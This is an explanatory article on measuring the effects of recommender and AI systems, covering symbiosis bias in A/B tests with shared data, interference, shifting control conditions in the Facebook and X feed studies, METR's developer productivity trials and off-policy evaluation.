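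A mixed experiment, with some users on each algorithm, measures neither term. If **z** is the actual list of assignments, a treated user's outcome is Y_it(1, d*_t(**z**, d₁)) and a control user's is Y_it(0, d*_t(**z**, d₁)). Recruiting more users does not help, because we observe neither outcome of interest for any user, whereas in an ordinary trial we observe one of the two for each person.

Brennan and colleagues also offer a simpler model, which describes the outcomes after the data have settled:

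Y_i = β + δM + Σ w_ij γ

β is the base score of the user's algorithm, M is the number of items it can recommend and δ is the benefit per item. The last term adds up what the algorithm gains from other users' data. The weight w_ij is how much user j's data inform user i's recommendations, and γ is the size of the gain, which depends on the algorithms that i and j have.

Suppose the base scores and the benefits of the catalogue are equal, each user's weights add up to 1, and the gains are as follows.

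| | Gain from control data | Gain from treatment data |
|---|---|---|
| Control user | 1 | 3 |
| Treated user | 2 | 4 |

In a half-and-half test, control users score (1 + 3)/2 = 2 on average and treated users score (2 + 4)/2 = 3, a difference of 1. If everyone had the new algorithm the average would be 4, and if everyone had the old one it would be 1, so the total treatment effect is 3. The test understates this effect because the old algorithm learns partly from the more useful data that the new one produces, and the new one learns partly from the old one's worse data.

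The test could even make the worse system look better. If control users gained 6 from treatment data instead of 3, they would average 3.5 and beat the treated users, even though a full rollout would still bring an improvement of 3.

### When the worse algorithm wins

In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) study how likely such a reversal is for bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options whose average rewards they don't know. These algorithms have to balance exploiting the option that looks best against exploring the others to learn more about them.

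One example is a platform that recommends cleaning companies and learns from users' ratings. A greedy algorithm always recommends the company with the best average rating so far. If the best company gets a few bad ratings early on, the algorithm may never recommend it again. The satisfaction lost by not always choosing the best company, called regret, then grows in proportion to the number of users. With a well-chosen amount of exploration, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users.

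When a greedy algorithm shares data with one that explores, it benefits from the exploration without doing any itself. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing. The greedy algorithm therefore wins the test, but after a rollout it no longer receives data from an exploring algorithm, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of users.

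Sharing data is less of a concern when the worse algorithm explores too much. That algorithm wastes recommendations whether or not it shares data, so the test still ranks it below its rival. The proofs cover particular families of algorithms, but they give evaluators a reason to check whether an algorithm explores too much or too little.

Jeunen found a similar change of ranking in a simulation of two million rounds with 11 items, whose click rates ranged from 5% to 15%. When the methods learned from pooled data, the greedy ones did very well, and a method that sometimes recommends a random item came last. That method came second when each learned only from its own data, behind Thompson sampling, which chooses each item in proportion to its estimated chance of being the best. The simulation is much simpler than any real platform, and Jeunen notes that the versions in a real test may differ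 less in how much they explore, which would make the bias smaller.

Companies often introduce a new algorithm in stages, and Li and colleagues use these stages to check whether an A/B test may have misled. If giving more traffic to the apparent winner lowers the average outcome over all users, the winner may have been relying on its rival's exploration. This check needs no new infrastructure. But demand can also change between stages, so a fall in the average is a reason to investigate, not proof of a reversal.

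### Which feedback loops to keep

Brennan and colleagues hold that an A/B test should measure feedback loops within each algorithm and suppress those between the two, which cause symbiosis bias. After a rollout, the new algorithm will still learn from the data it produces, so that loop is part of its effect. It will no longer learn from the other algorithm's data, because that algorithm will have been replaced.

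Freezing both models during the test would be the simplest remedy, but it won't work here because it stops each model from learning from its own data as well as from the other's. Pinning the model version, as trial guidelines advise, has the same drawback.

The principle follows from the definition of the total treatment effect, in which a single algorithm serves everyone. A company that always runs several algorithms on shared data needs to estimate a different quantity. Its algorithms normally learn from each other's data, so a test that pools data may be closer to what it needs.

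### Separate data and separate catalogues

Data diversion is the most direct way to break the feedback loop between the two algorithms. The company randomises users as usual but trains each algorithm only on data from its own group.

The main objection to siloing the data is that each algorithm has less to learn from. In the worked example, each now learns from half as many users, so the treated users' gain falls from 4 to 2 and the control users' gain from 1 to 0.5. The test shows a difference of 1.5, which is closer than 1 to the real effect of 3 but still only half of it. If both gains fell by the same amount, the test would still show the real effect, but here the new algorithm loses 2 points and the old one only 0.5.

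Unequal groups make the problem worse. If a cautious company gives the new algorithm 10% of its users, that algorithm learns from a tenth of the data and the old one from nine tenths. Brennan and colleagues describe a partial solution, which is to compare two small groups of equal size and keep everyone else on the old algorithm but out of the analysis. Both groups then have the same amount of data, but far less than they would after a rollout, so an algorithm that improves quickly with more data will still look worse than it should.

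User-corpus co-diversion also randomises the items. Treated users see only treated items, and control users see only control items, so a video that one algorithm makes popular cannot appear in the other's recommendations. The drawback is that each algorithm has only half the data and half the catalogue. Suppose the full catalogue adds 2 points to the new algorithm's score and 1 point to the old one's. The total treatment effect in the example rises to 4, but data diversion would give an estimate of 2.5 and co-diversion an estimate of 2. Companies that use co-diversion therefore need to know how performance changes with catalogue size to extrapolate to the full catalogue.

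### Clusters and switchbacks

In cluster randomisation, the company keeps the data pooled but groups users with similar tastes and assigns each whole group to one algorithm. Since a recommender learns about a user mostly from similar people, most of the relevant data then come from users with the same algorithm. In the worked example, the test shows a difference of 2.8 if 10% of the weight crosses between clusters, and clustering beats data diversion as long as less than 75% crosses.

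Randomizing by cluster makes the test less precise, because it has only as many independent units as clusters. Brennan and colleagues estimate that the error grows by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of users per cluster, so 10,000 users in 100 clusters would give about ten times the error. That is close to a worst case, because a cluster's average usually varies less than a single user's outcome.

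A switchback design alternates between the algorithms, giving every user the old one for one period and the new one for the next. However, effects carry over between periods. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who sees a recommendation from one algorithm and buys the product after the switch. Training data also carry over unless the company removes them. Comparisons between periods must also account for changes in demand with the seasons and the economy. Brennan and colleagues add that switchbacks expose a large share of traffic to an untested algorithm for short periods, which makes them unattractive for a platform like the one they study.

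### Simulations and a field test

To compare the designs, Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods, with ten new items in each period. Users received random recommendations for the first ten periods, then entered an experiment that compared two of four algorithms at a time: one that was given each user's exact tastes, one that recommended at random, one that recommended items similar to those the user had chosen before, and one that recommended items chosen by similar users. The experiment measured how often users took up an item.

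The ordinary pooled test was biased for most pairs of algorithms. In the worst cases, it exaggerated an algorithm's take-up rate by nearly a factor of ten. Often one algorithm gained much more from the other's data than the reverse. The bias usually shrank as an algorithm's share of users grew, which fits the idea that the algorithm had been benefiting from the other's exploration.

In the main setting, data diversion, co-diversion and clustering all reduced the bias, with co-diversion the most effective and clustering the least. But the order depended on the algorithms and on how sharply users' tastes differed. When tastes were very distinct, co-diversion gave the most biased take-up rate for one of the algorithms. Clustering had wider error bars than the others, but it never introduced a new bias in the opposite direction, as smaller datasets and catalogues can. A company can't choose a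 design from a simulation with 100 users, but the results show that none of the three is best in every setting.

The field evidence comes from a recommender with millions of users. A 25% test randomised whole countries and gave the treated ones more content that had been published recently. If data leaked between the groups, control countries with tastes similar to the treated countries' should also have started to watch more of this content. Consistent with this, the more a control country's viewing had overlapped with that of treated countries before the test, the more it engaged with recent content during the test. Among treated countries, the correlation was close to zero.

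This pattern is hard to explain without some leakage, and randomising by country makes it less likely that users passed the videos on to friends in the other group. But the pattern is a correlation across countries, and countries that share tastes with the treated ones may differ from the rest in other ways. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis isn't fully rigorous. It supports the existence of symbiosis bias in a real system but does not show how much the bias distorted the measured effect.

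### Weighting and filtering the shared data

Instead of discarding a rival's data, an evaluator can give each record a weight. Si proposes weighted training, a form of importance weighting, which makes data from one source resemble data from another. A separate model estimates the probability that a given record came from the treatment group. To train the new algorithm, the company multiplies the record's influence by

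weight = P(treatment | record) / p

where p is the share of users in the treatment group. The old algorithm's weight is (1 − P(treatment | record)) / (1 − p). In a half-and-half test, a record with an 80% chance of coming from the treatment group counts 1.6 times for the new algorithm and 0.4 times for the old one. If the two algorithms recommend the same things, every weight is 1 and both learn from all the data. Si proves that, among all weights that recover the right data distribution, these vary the least, so they waste the least data.

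The method requires two training runs and an extra model. Brennan and colleagues also doubt that platforms can always estimate these probabilities well.

Si tested it on a simulation of the video platform with 1.28 million users, repeating each experiment 100 times. The two versions differed only in how much weight they gave to finishing a video. The table shows results for the effect on the share of short videos. The spread is the standard deviation across the 100 repeats, and both bias and spread are in percentage points. The last column comes from tests of two identical versions, where 5% of results should be significant by chance.

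| Training method | Bias (spread), 50% treated | Bias (spread), 20% treated | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 1.8 (0.2) | 1.7 (0.2) | 4% |
| Frozen models | 1.1 (0.1) | 1.3 (0.1) | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 (1.5) | −1.9 (2.0) | 94% |
| Weighted training | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.2 (0.4) | 45% |

Weighted training had the smallest bias in both cases. Training on separate data removed most of the bias on average when the groups were equal, but individual results varied so much that a typical one was hardly more accurate than one from pooled data. With only 20% of users treated, separate data gave more bias than pooling, and a typical result was less accurate. Freezing the models removed less than half of the bias.

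On one outcome, two identical versions with separate data looked significantly different in 94% of tests, and weighted training still gave false positives in 45%. On the other two outcomes, watching time and finishing rate, the figures were 60% to 65% for separate data and about 10% for weighted training. A standard significance test treats users as independent, but everyone in a group gets recommendations from the same model. If that model happens to train slightly differently from the other group's model, results for the whole group shift together. Pooling avoids this because both groups share one model. A company that separates its data therefore also needs a new way to calculate margins of error, which Si leaves to future work.

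A cruder alternative is to keep only some of the rival's records. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) presents such a filter for online advertising, where a model picks an ad and bids for the space to show it. The model gets a training record only if the bid wins. The filter keeps a rival's record if the new model would have ranked the same ad highly and bid at least nearly as much. In simulation, the strictest filter on the choice of ad kept about a fifth of the rival's records. The resulting model was closer to one trained without any rival than were the models produced by pooling or full separation.

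They then tested the idea on live traffic, which is rare in this field. A reference model served all the traffic for two days, so that it learned only from its own data. Later, it ran for three days alongside four versions trained on mixed logs. The reference model's cost per click was 19.6 in local currency, compared with 9.7 for the pooled version, 10.7 for the fully separated one, and 20.0 and 24.9 for the two filtered versions.

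The filtered versions were closer to the reference, but the evidence is weak. The test covered one advertiser, and the 95% intervals for the reference (13 to 32) and the pooled version (6 to 20) overlap. The reference had also trained on earlier days than the others. Another drawback of choosing a filter this way is that the company must first send all the traffic in some part of its market to the new model.

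### Shared rooms, creators and tired users

Separate training data do nothing about other things that the two groups share. On a booking site, users in both groups compete for the same rooms. Goli, Lambrecht and Yoganarasimhan (2023), in *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking Experiments*, illustrate this with three hotels, each with one cheap room and one expensive one, and two users who arrive in turn. Users always consider the hotel at the top of the list, consider the second half the time and the third a quarter of the time. They always book a cheap room at a hotel they consider, but if only the expensive one is left, they book it half the time. (For simplicity, a user can book several hotels.)

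One algorithm ranks the hotels A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. If both users get the first ranking, the second user always finds A's cheap room taken. In an A/B test, the other user sees A ranked last, so the cheap room is more often still free. The test therefore predicts 1.56 bookings per user for the first algorithm, but a full rollout would bring 1.42. The prediction is exactly right for hotel B, which has the same position in both rankings.

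Goli and colleagues found signs of such interference in data from a travel site, covering 43 million searches in 2014 and 2015. The site ran a series of tests in which its main ranking algorithm, Genesis, received different shares of the traffic. When Genesis's share rose sharply between the last two tests, its click rate fell by about 11% overnight. The other two algorithms that ran in both tests showed no such drop, so a general change in demand or in the site is an unlikely cause. Genesis's click rate fell by about 44% for hotels that it ranked differently from the mix of algorithms as a whole, compared with 7% for the other hotels.

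Goli and colleagues corrected the estimates by generalizing from hotel B. When a hotel's position under Genesis matches its average position across all the algorithms in a test, its demand in that test should be close to its demand after a full rollout. Across many past tests, most hotels, or similar ones, will have been in that situation at some point. Goli and colleagues trained neural networks to predict demand from a hotel's features and the gap between the two positions, then set the gap to zero to estimate demand after a full rollout. By this estimate, the raw results of the second-to-last test overstated Genesis's clicks by 15% and its bookings by 28%. In the last test, where Genesis handled more of the traffic, the raw results understated clicks by 3% and overstated bookings by about 10%.

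The method works for several kinds of interference and needs a long record of past experiments but no specially designed one. However, the site never gave Genesis all of its traffic in this period, so the corrected figures are predictions that nobody has checked against a full rollout. Goli and colleagues also cite Blake and Coey's study of eBay marketing emails, which helped some users win auctions that others then lost. This interference made the estimated effect wrong by a factor of two.

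Interference can also make a new system look worse than it is. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025), by two researchers at the games platform Roblox, argues that small tests favour the incumbent. When 1% of users are on a new algorithm, the old one runs in almost the same conditions as it would alone, but the new one runs in conditions the old one has shaped. Creators have little reason to adapt their work to an algorithm that serves so few users, and multiplayer games may not have enough players in the test group.

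The paper reports that a new thumbnail format showed no significant effect in A/B tests but a positive one after launch, possibly because creators then updated their images. Changes to ranking algorithms also had larger effects after launch than before. The paper gives no effect sizes, and comparisons before and after a launch can pick up other changes, so these cases illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is. A better check would be to watch whether the effect grows as the new version's share of traffic rises towards half.

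The learner can also be the person using the system. Suppose a study flips a coin for every decision to determine whether a doctor sees an algorithm's alert. Wrong alerts teach the doctor to ignore later ones, which is known as alert fatigue. Because the coin flips hide half of the alerts, the doctor stays more attentive than if every alert were shown, and the study overstates the algorithm's benefit. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) derives the size of this bias in a simple model. In that model, the bias in a long study is largest when a better-than-chance algorithm is right 75% of the time. A perfect algorithm causes no fatigue, and one that is right only half the time has no benefit for fatigue to reduce. Assigning each doctor to one condition for the whole study would let fatigue build up as it would in normal use, but the study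 would need many more doctors.

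## What if the comparison condition changes or cannot be restored?

Even an experiment free of interference needs something stable to compare the new system with. Facebook altered its standard feed while researchers were using it as the control. On X, researchers could switch the feed algorithm off but couldn't undo its earlier effects. A trial of AI coding tools needed developers to do half their work without AI, but many refused.

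### Facebook changes the control

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election campaign. The treatment group got a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top, while the control group kept the standard feed, which is ranked by an algorithm. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

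Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the ranked feed was not in its normal state during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In that period Meta made 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The original paper did not report these changes.

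The public knows the details of only a few of Meta's "break glass" measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, based on a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for the congressional committee on the attack of 6 January 2021. Under some of them, Facebook demoted posts that its software judged likely to be hate speech or incitement, in proportion to that likelihood. A post rated 60% likely to break the rules lost 60% of its distribution. Other measures demoted publishers with a low score for news quality, or posts containing keywords about voter fraud. Meta withdrew the keyword measure on 30 November and several others in early December, then brought them back after 6 January. The control condition therefore changed more than once within three months, and some of the changes directly affected the kind of content the experiment was measuring.

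Bagchi and colleagues estimated the size of the shift from a separate Meta dataset on views of news links. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% after the election. In the experiment, the untrustworthy share in the ranked feed was 59.1% of the share in the chronological feed, a gap of about 41%. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, a rough calculation puts it at 59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78% of the chronological feed's share without them, which shrinks the gap to 22%. But election day came about 40 days into the 90-day experiment, and if the 24% applies only to the days after it, the gap shrinks to about 32%.

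Neither figure is a proper correction, because Bagchi and colleagues classified news outlets by their ratings for factual reporting, while the original study counted posts from sources with at least two reports against them. The link to the emergency changes also rests on timing. The share of views going to trustworthy outlets stayed high until early March, although Meta had withdrawn several of the known measures in early December. But election misinformation may have surged in the same weeks, in which case the changes had a larger effect than 24%.

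### Two estimands for one experiment

Jackson reports that the researchers stand by their study's process and results. They had already acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. In effect, they argue that the emergency changes limit how far the findings generalise but do not make them invalid.

Whether that is right depends on the estimand. The experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of a chronological feed compared with whatever ranked feed Facebook was running in those three months, because both groups lived through the same weeks and the emergency measures were part of the control condition. Another possible estimand is the effect compared with Facebook's ordinary ranked feed. For much of the experiment nobody in the control group had that feed, so a larger sample would not have helped.

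The defence therefore succeeds for the first estimand, and the changes undermine the study's validity only for the second. But most readers care about the second. The paper's abstract draws a conclusion about "social media algorithms" in general, and Meta has cited the research as evidence that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume. Neither claim follows from a comparison with a feed in emergency mode.

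The second estimand is also hard to define, because Facebook's ordinary feed changes over time. For example, Meta stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old and, as far as the public knows, has never reversed that change.

If the researchers had known the date of each change, they could have split the data at those dates and compared the gap in exposure before a change with the gap after it, because random assignment holds within every week of an experiment. This would work less well for attitudes, because a person's answers in a survey at the end reflect the whole sequence of feeds. But the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures are still not public. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the researchers registered their plans in advance while the platform registers nothing. A company that knew it was being studied could therefore adjust its algorithm to look better, though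 they do not show that Meta did so.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without the platform's cooperation. They could do this because X users in 2023 could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered these posts and added others. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed they already used, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

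The study contains two experiments. About 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and a random half of them switched the algorithm on. The other 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, and a random half of them switched it off. Most earlier work, including the Facebook study, had tested only switching the algorithm off.

| Outcome (%) | Chronological, stayed | Chronological, switched on | Algorithmic, stayed | Algorithmic, switched off |
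|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on raised the first figure by 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7), the second by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) and the third by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). It moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. It also raised engagement with X by 0.14 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.25). Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

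If switching off undid what switching on does, the two effects would sum to zero. Checking their sum is better than noting that one effect is significant and the other is not, which doesn't prove that they differ. On the overall index, the effect is 0.124 for switching on and 0.017 for switching off. Their sum is 0.141, and the reported interval and p-value imply a standard error of about 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The second experiment also had enough power to detect a reversal, with 3,759 participants against 1,206 in the first and a 95% interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06.

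### Why switching off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Posts from political activists made up 27% of the algorithmic feed and 22% of the chronological one, while posts from news organisations made up 11% and 27%. The algorithmic feed also had slightly more conservative content. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). Those who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already found.

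The researchers tested this explanation with a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts a participant would see under each setting. A chronological feed contains only posts from followed accounts, so it can show the lasting effect of new follows. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 9.0 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts (2.6 to 15.5) than those of people who had never switched, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. Returning to the chronological setting therefore doesn't restore a user's earlier feed.

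This is an example of path dependence, in which past exposure to a system leaves effects that removing it does not undo. In the notation of potential outcomes, Y now needs two entries, one for the feed a person had before and one for the feed they have now:

effect of switching on = Y(chronological, algorithmic) − Y(chronological, chronological)

effect of switching off = Y(algorithmic, chronological) − Y(algorithmic, algorithmic)

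In an ordinary held-fixed test, only the current condition matters, so removing a system has the opposite effect of introducing it. With path dependence, one effect can't be inferred from the other. A test that removes an established system estimates only the effect of removal, which may be close to zero even if introducing the system changed a great deal. This may be why the Facebook experiment found no change in attitudes, since it also took an algorithm away from people who had used it for years. The X result makes this explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the two experiments involved different platforms, years and owners.

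The main weakness of the X study is that users had chosen their starting feeds. The algorithmic feed was the default, so everyone on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. These users were somewhat older, more educated and more interested in news. The results held after reweighting the groups to match on such traits, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could lead people both to choose the chronological feed and to react more strongly to new content. The asymmetry would then reflect differences between the two groups of users rather than a lasting effect of the algorithm. To separate these explanations, researchers could add a third phase in which they return a random half of the users who had just switched to the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, and check whether their attitudes go back to where they began.

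Participants also did not always comply. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the observed rate among those with the browser extension was 89%. The estimates above are effects of being assigned a feed, but the estimates for people who complied were very similar. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% compared with 20.9%), but the results held when this was checked. The evidence on the mechanism is weaker than the evidence on attitudes, because only 2,387 participants had their followed accounts recorded and only 599 ran the extension at the end. X may also have changed its algorithm during the seven weeks, and an independent team could not have known.

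### Developers who won't work without AI

People can also decline the comparison condition. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the first of two trials by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer was allowed to use AI. The developers described every task before the flip, so the tools could not influence what counted as a task. The estimand was the percentage change in completion time:

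S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that tasks would take 24% less time with AI, and after the study they still believed that it had saved them 20% of their time.

These tools dated from early 2025. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer ones. It collected over 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports a change in task time of −18% for the returning developers (−38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). At these estimates, a 100-minute task would take returning developers 82 minutes and new ones 96, but both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small slowdown.

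METR regards these figures as unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. If AI cuts five of them to 90 minutes and the other five to 30, it reduces the average time by 40%. But if the developer submits only the first five to the trial, the estimated reduction would be 10%.

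If developers hold tasks back before the coin flip, the comparison between the remaining tasks is still fair. Tasks abandoned after the flip are a bigger problem, because the completed tasks in the two conditions may then differ in difficulty. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can make the estimate wrong even for the tasks that developers submitted. If they mostly abandoned long tasks, the average time without AI is too low, which makes AI look less useful than it was. Time had also become hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

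METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. That seems likely, because most of the known problems would make the estimates too low, but the data cannot show how much larger it is. The change from +19% to −18% is also not a reliable measure of how much AI improved in a year, because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also put off some developers, and the ten who returned had chosen to do so.

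Using AI may also change how well developers work without it. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers get out of practice, forbidding AI in 2026 does not recreate the way they worked before they had it. The trial would then measure what developers who rely on AI lose when it is taken away. That loss could be larger than what they gained by adopting AI, and METR's design can't distinguish the two.

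### Replacing the no-AI condition

METR proposes six ways forward, three of which are experiments. The closest to the original design is a shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse or drop out. Because it keeps the same estimand, it seems the best of the six for measuring time saved on ordinary work. But it will get more expensive as the tools improve, because doing tasks without AI will take more and more extra effort.

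Giving every developer the same fixed task would stop them from choosing what to submit, but it would also make the trial less realistic. Becker and colleagues criticise an earlier trial of this kind, which found a 56% speed-up when developers wrote a very basic web server. Few developers spend most of their time on such tasks, and AI models have probably been trained on many similar programs.

The third option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants could no longer hold back particular tasks to avoid randomisation. The design could also capture changes in what people choose to work on. However, even more people would refuse to join if they might have to give up AI completely. The sample would also be smaller, since a trial with 57 developers would have 57 independent units instead of more than 800.

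Automated evaluations don't need a human control group, but like other benchmarks, they measure what an AI agent can do by itself, not how much working with it helps a person.

The remaining two options are observational data and questionnaires, and METR has tried both. For its observational study, METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The model's estimate replaces a control group in this method. The method also counts tasks that people would not have done without AI. If AI builds a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, the method records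 a large saving, even though the person might otherwise have skipped the chart. METR therefore treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

For the questionnaire, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their own productivity between February and April 2026. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Asking about value is an improvement because it lets workers discount output that wasn't needed, such as the unnecessary chart. The answers are still guesses about how they would have done without AI, and the developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who knew of that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample is also weak, since only about 2% of the people contacted by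 email replied. Questionnaires are cheap and can follow the same people over time, so they may be better at showing trends than at measuring the size of the effect.

### More code, but few more releases

These results concern the time and value of individual tasks, but companies also want to know whether faster coding leads to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing and managing code. After developers had adopted all the available kinds of AI tool, their commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases (packaged versions meant for users) by only 30%.

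This was not a randomised trial, so the researchers had to find a comparison group. They faced a problem like METR's, because developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. They therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. This avoids including hidden users of the new tools in the comparison group, but it brings back the risk that something else changed between the two years.

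Two checks make a large error of this kind less likely. Before adoption, activity in the two groups followed the same trend. The researchers also applied their method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits after developers adopted it. After developers adopted coding agents that work under their supervision, commits rose by 109%. Even if the whole Docker rise appeared only because developers adopt tools in busy periods, most of the AI effect would remain.

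Even a control from 2024 includes some AI use, since chatbots and autocomplete tools were already common by then. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) separates software projects by their earlier exposure to AI. In projects where agents were the first AI tool, monthly commits rose by 36% after adoption. In those that already used AI in their code editors, commits rose by 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect of adopting a coding agent therefore depends on which AI tools a project already used, and it will probably shrink as the alternative to an agent becomes another AI tool. Code complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second, so the second group got more complex code without a clear gain in output.

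Demirer and colleagues find smaller effects the further a measure is from writing code. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Proposed changes (pull requests) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

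They explain this by bottlenecks. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release, and neither can easily replace the other. In their model, if the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

[0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3)

times as much. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3, for which the formula gives a 54% rise in files changed, close to the 51% in the data. If A grows without limit, the result approaches 1.59, so even an infinite supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%. The researchers chose the two parameters, 0.75 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, to fit the autocomplete figures, so the close match is no independent test. The formula predicts too little for agents, presumably because they also help with later stages,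 such as preparing the pull requests.

For the same developers in the same weeks, an evaluator who counted lines of code would therefore report an effect dozens of times larger than one who counted releases. Releases are closer to what a company or its customers want, but they lag behind the coding. The release estimate also covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, leaves out private and internal software, and does not account for quality.

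App store data partly show whether people use the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell from these data whether the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

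## Can past trials and logs show how an updated system will perform?

Few organisations can run a new experiment for every update. On a search engine's advertising system, one experiment typically takes a couple of months and requires a complete working version of the change. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) therefore uses existing records to estimate how the system would have performed if the new model had been running during the weeks when the data were collected. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, which means using data collected under one decision rule, or policy, to estimate how a new one would perform.

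A developer can easily test an updated image classifier by running it on old images, as in a benchmark. An updated recommender is harder to test on past data, because the log contains users' reactions only to the items they saw.

### Reweighting the log

Suppose a site's log covers 10,000 visits. On each visit, the old rule chose at random between item A, with a 90% chance, and item B, with a 10% chance. A appeared 9,000 times and got 450 clicks (5%), while B appeared 1,000 times and got 80 clicks (8%). The overall click rate was 5.3%. A new rule would show B 90% of the time.

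The inverse-propensity estimate corrects the mix of items by weighting each record:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of records, rᵢ is the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none), aᵢ is the item shown and xᵢ is what the system knew about the visit. The two π terms are the probabilities that the new and old rules give to that item. A click on A counts 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and a click on B counts 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the estimate is

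(450 × 1/9 + 80 × 9) / 10,000 = (50 + 720) / 10,000 = 7.7%

Weighted training corrects shared training data in a similar way.

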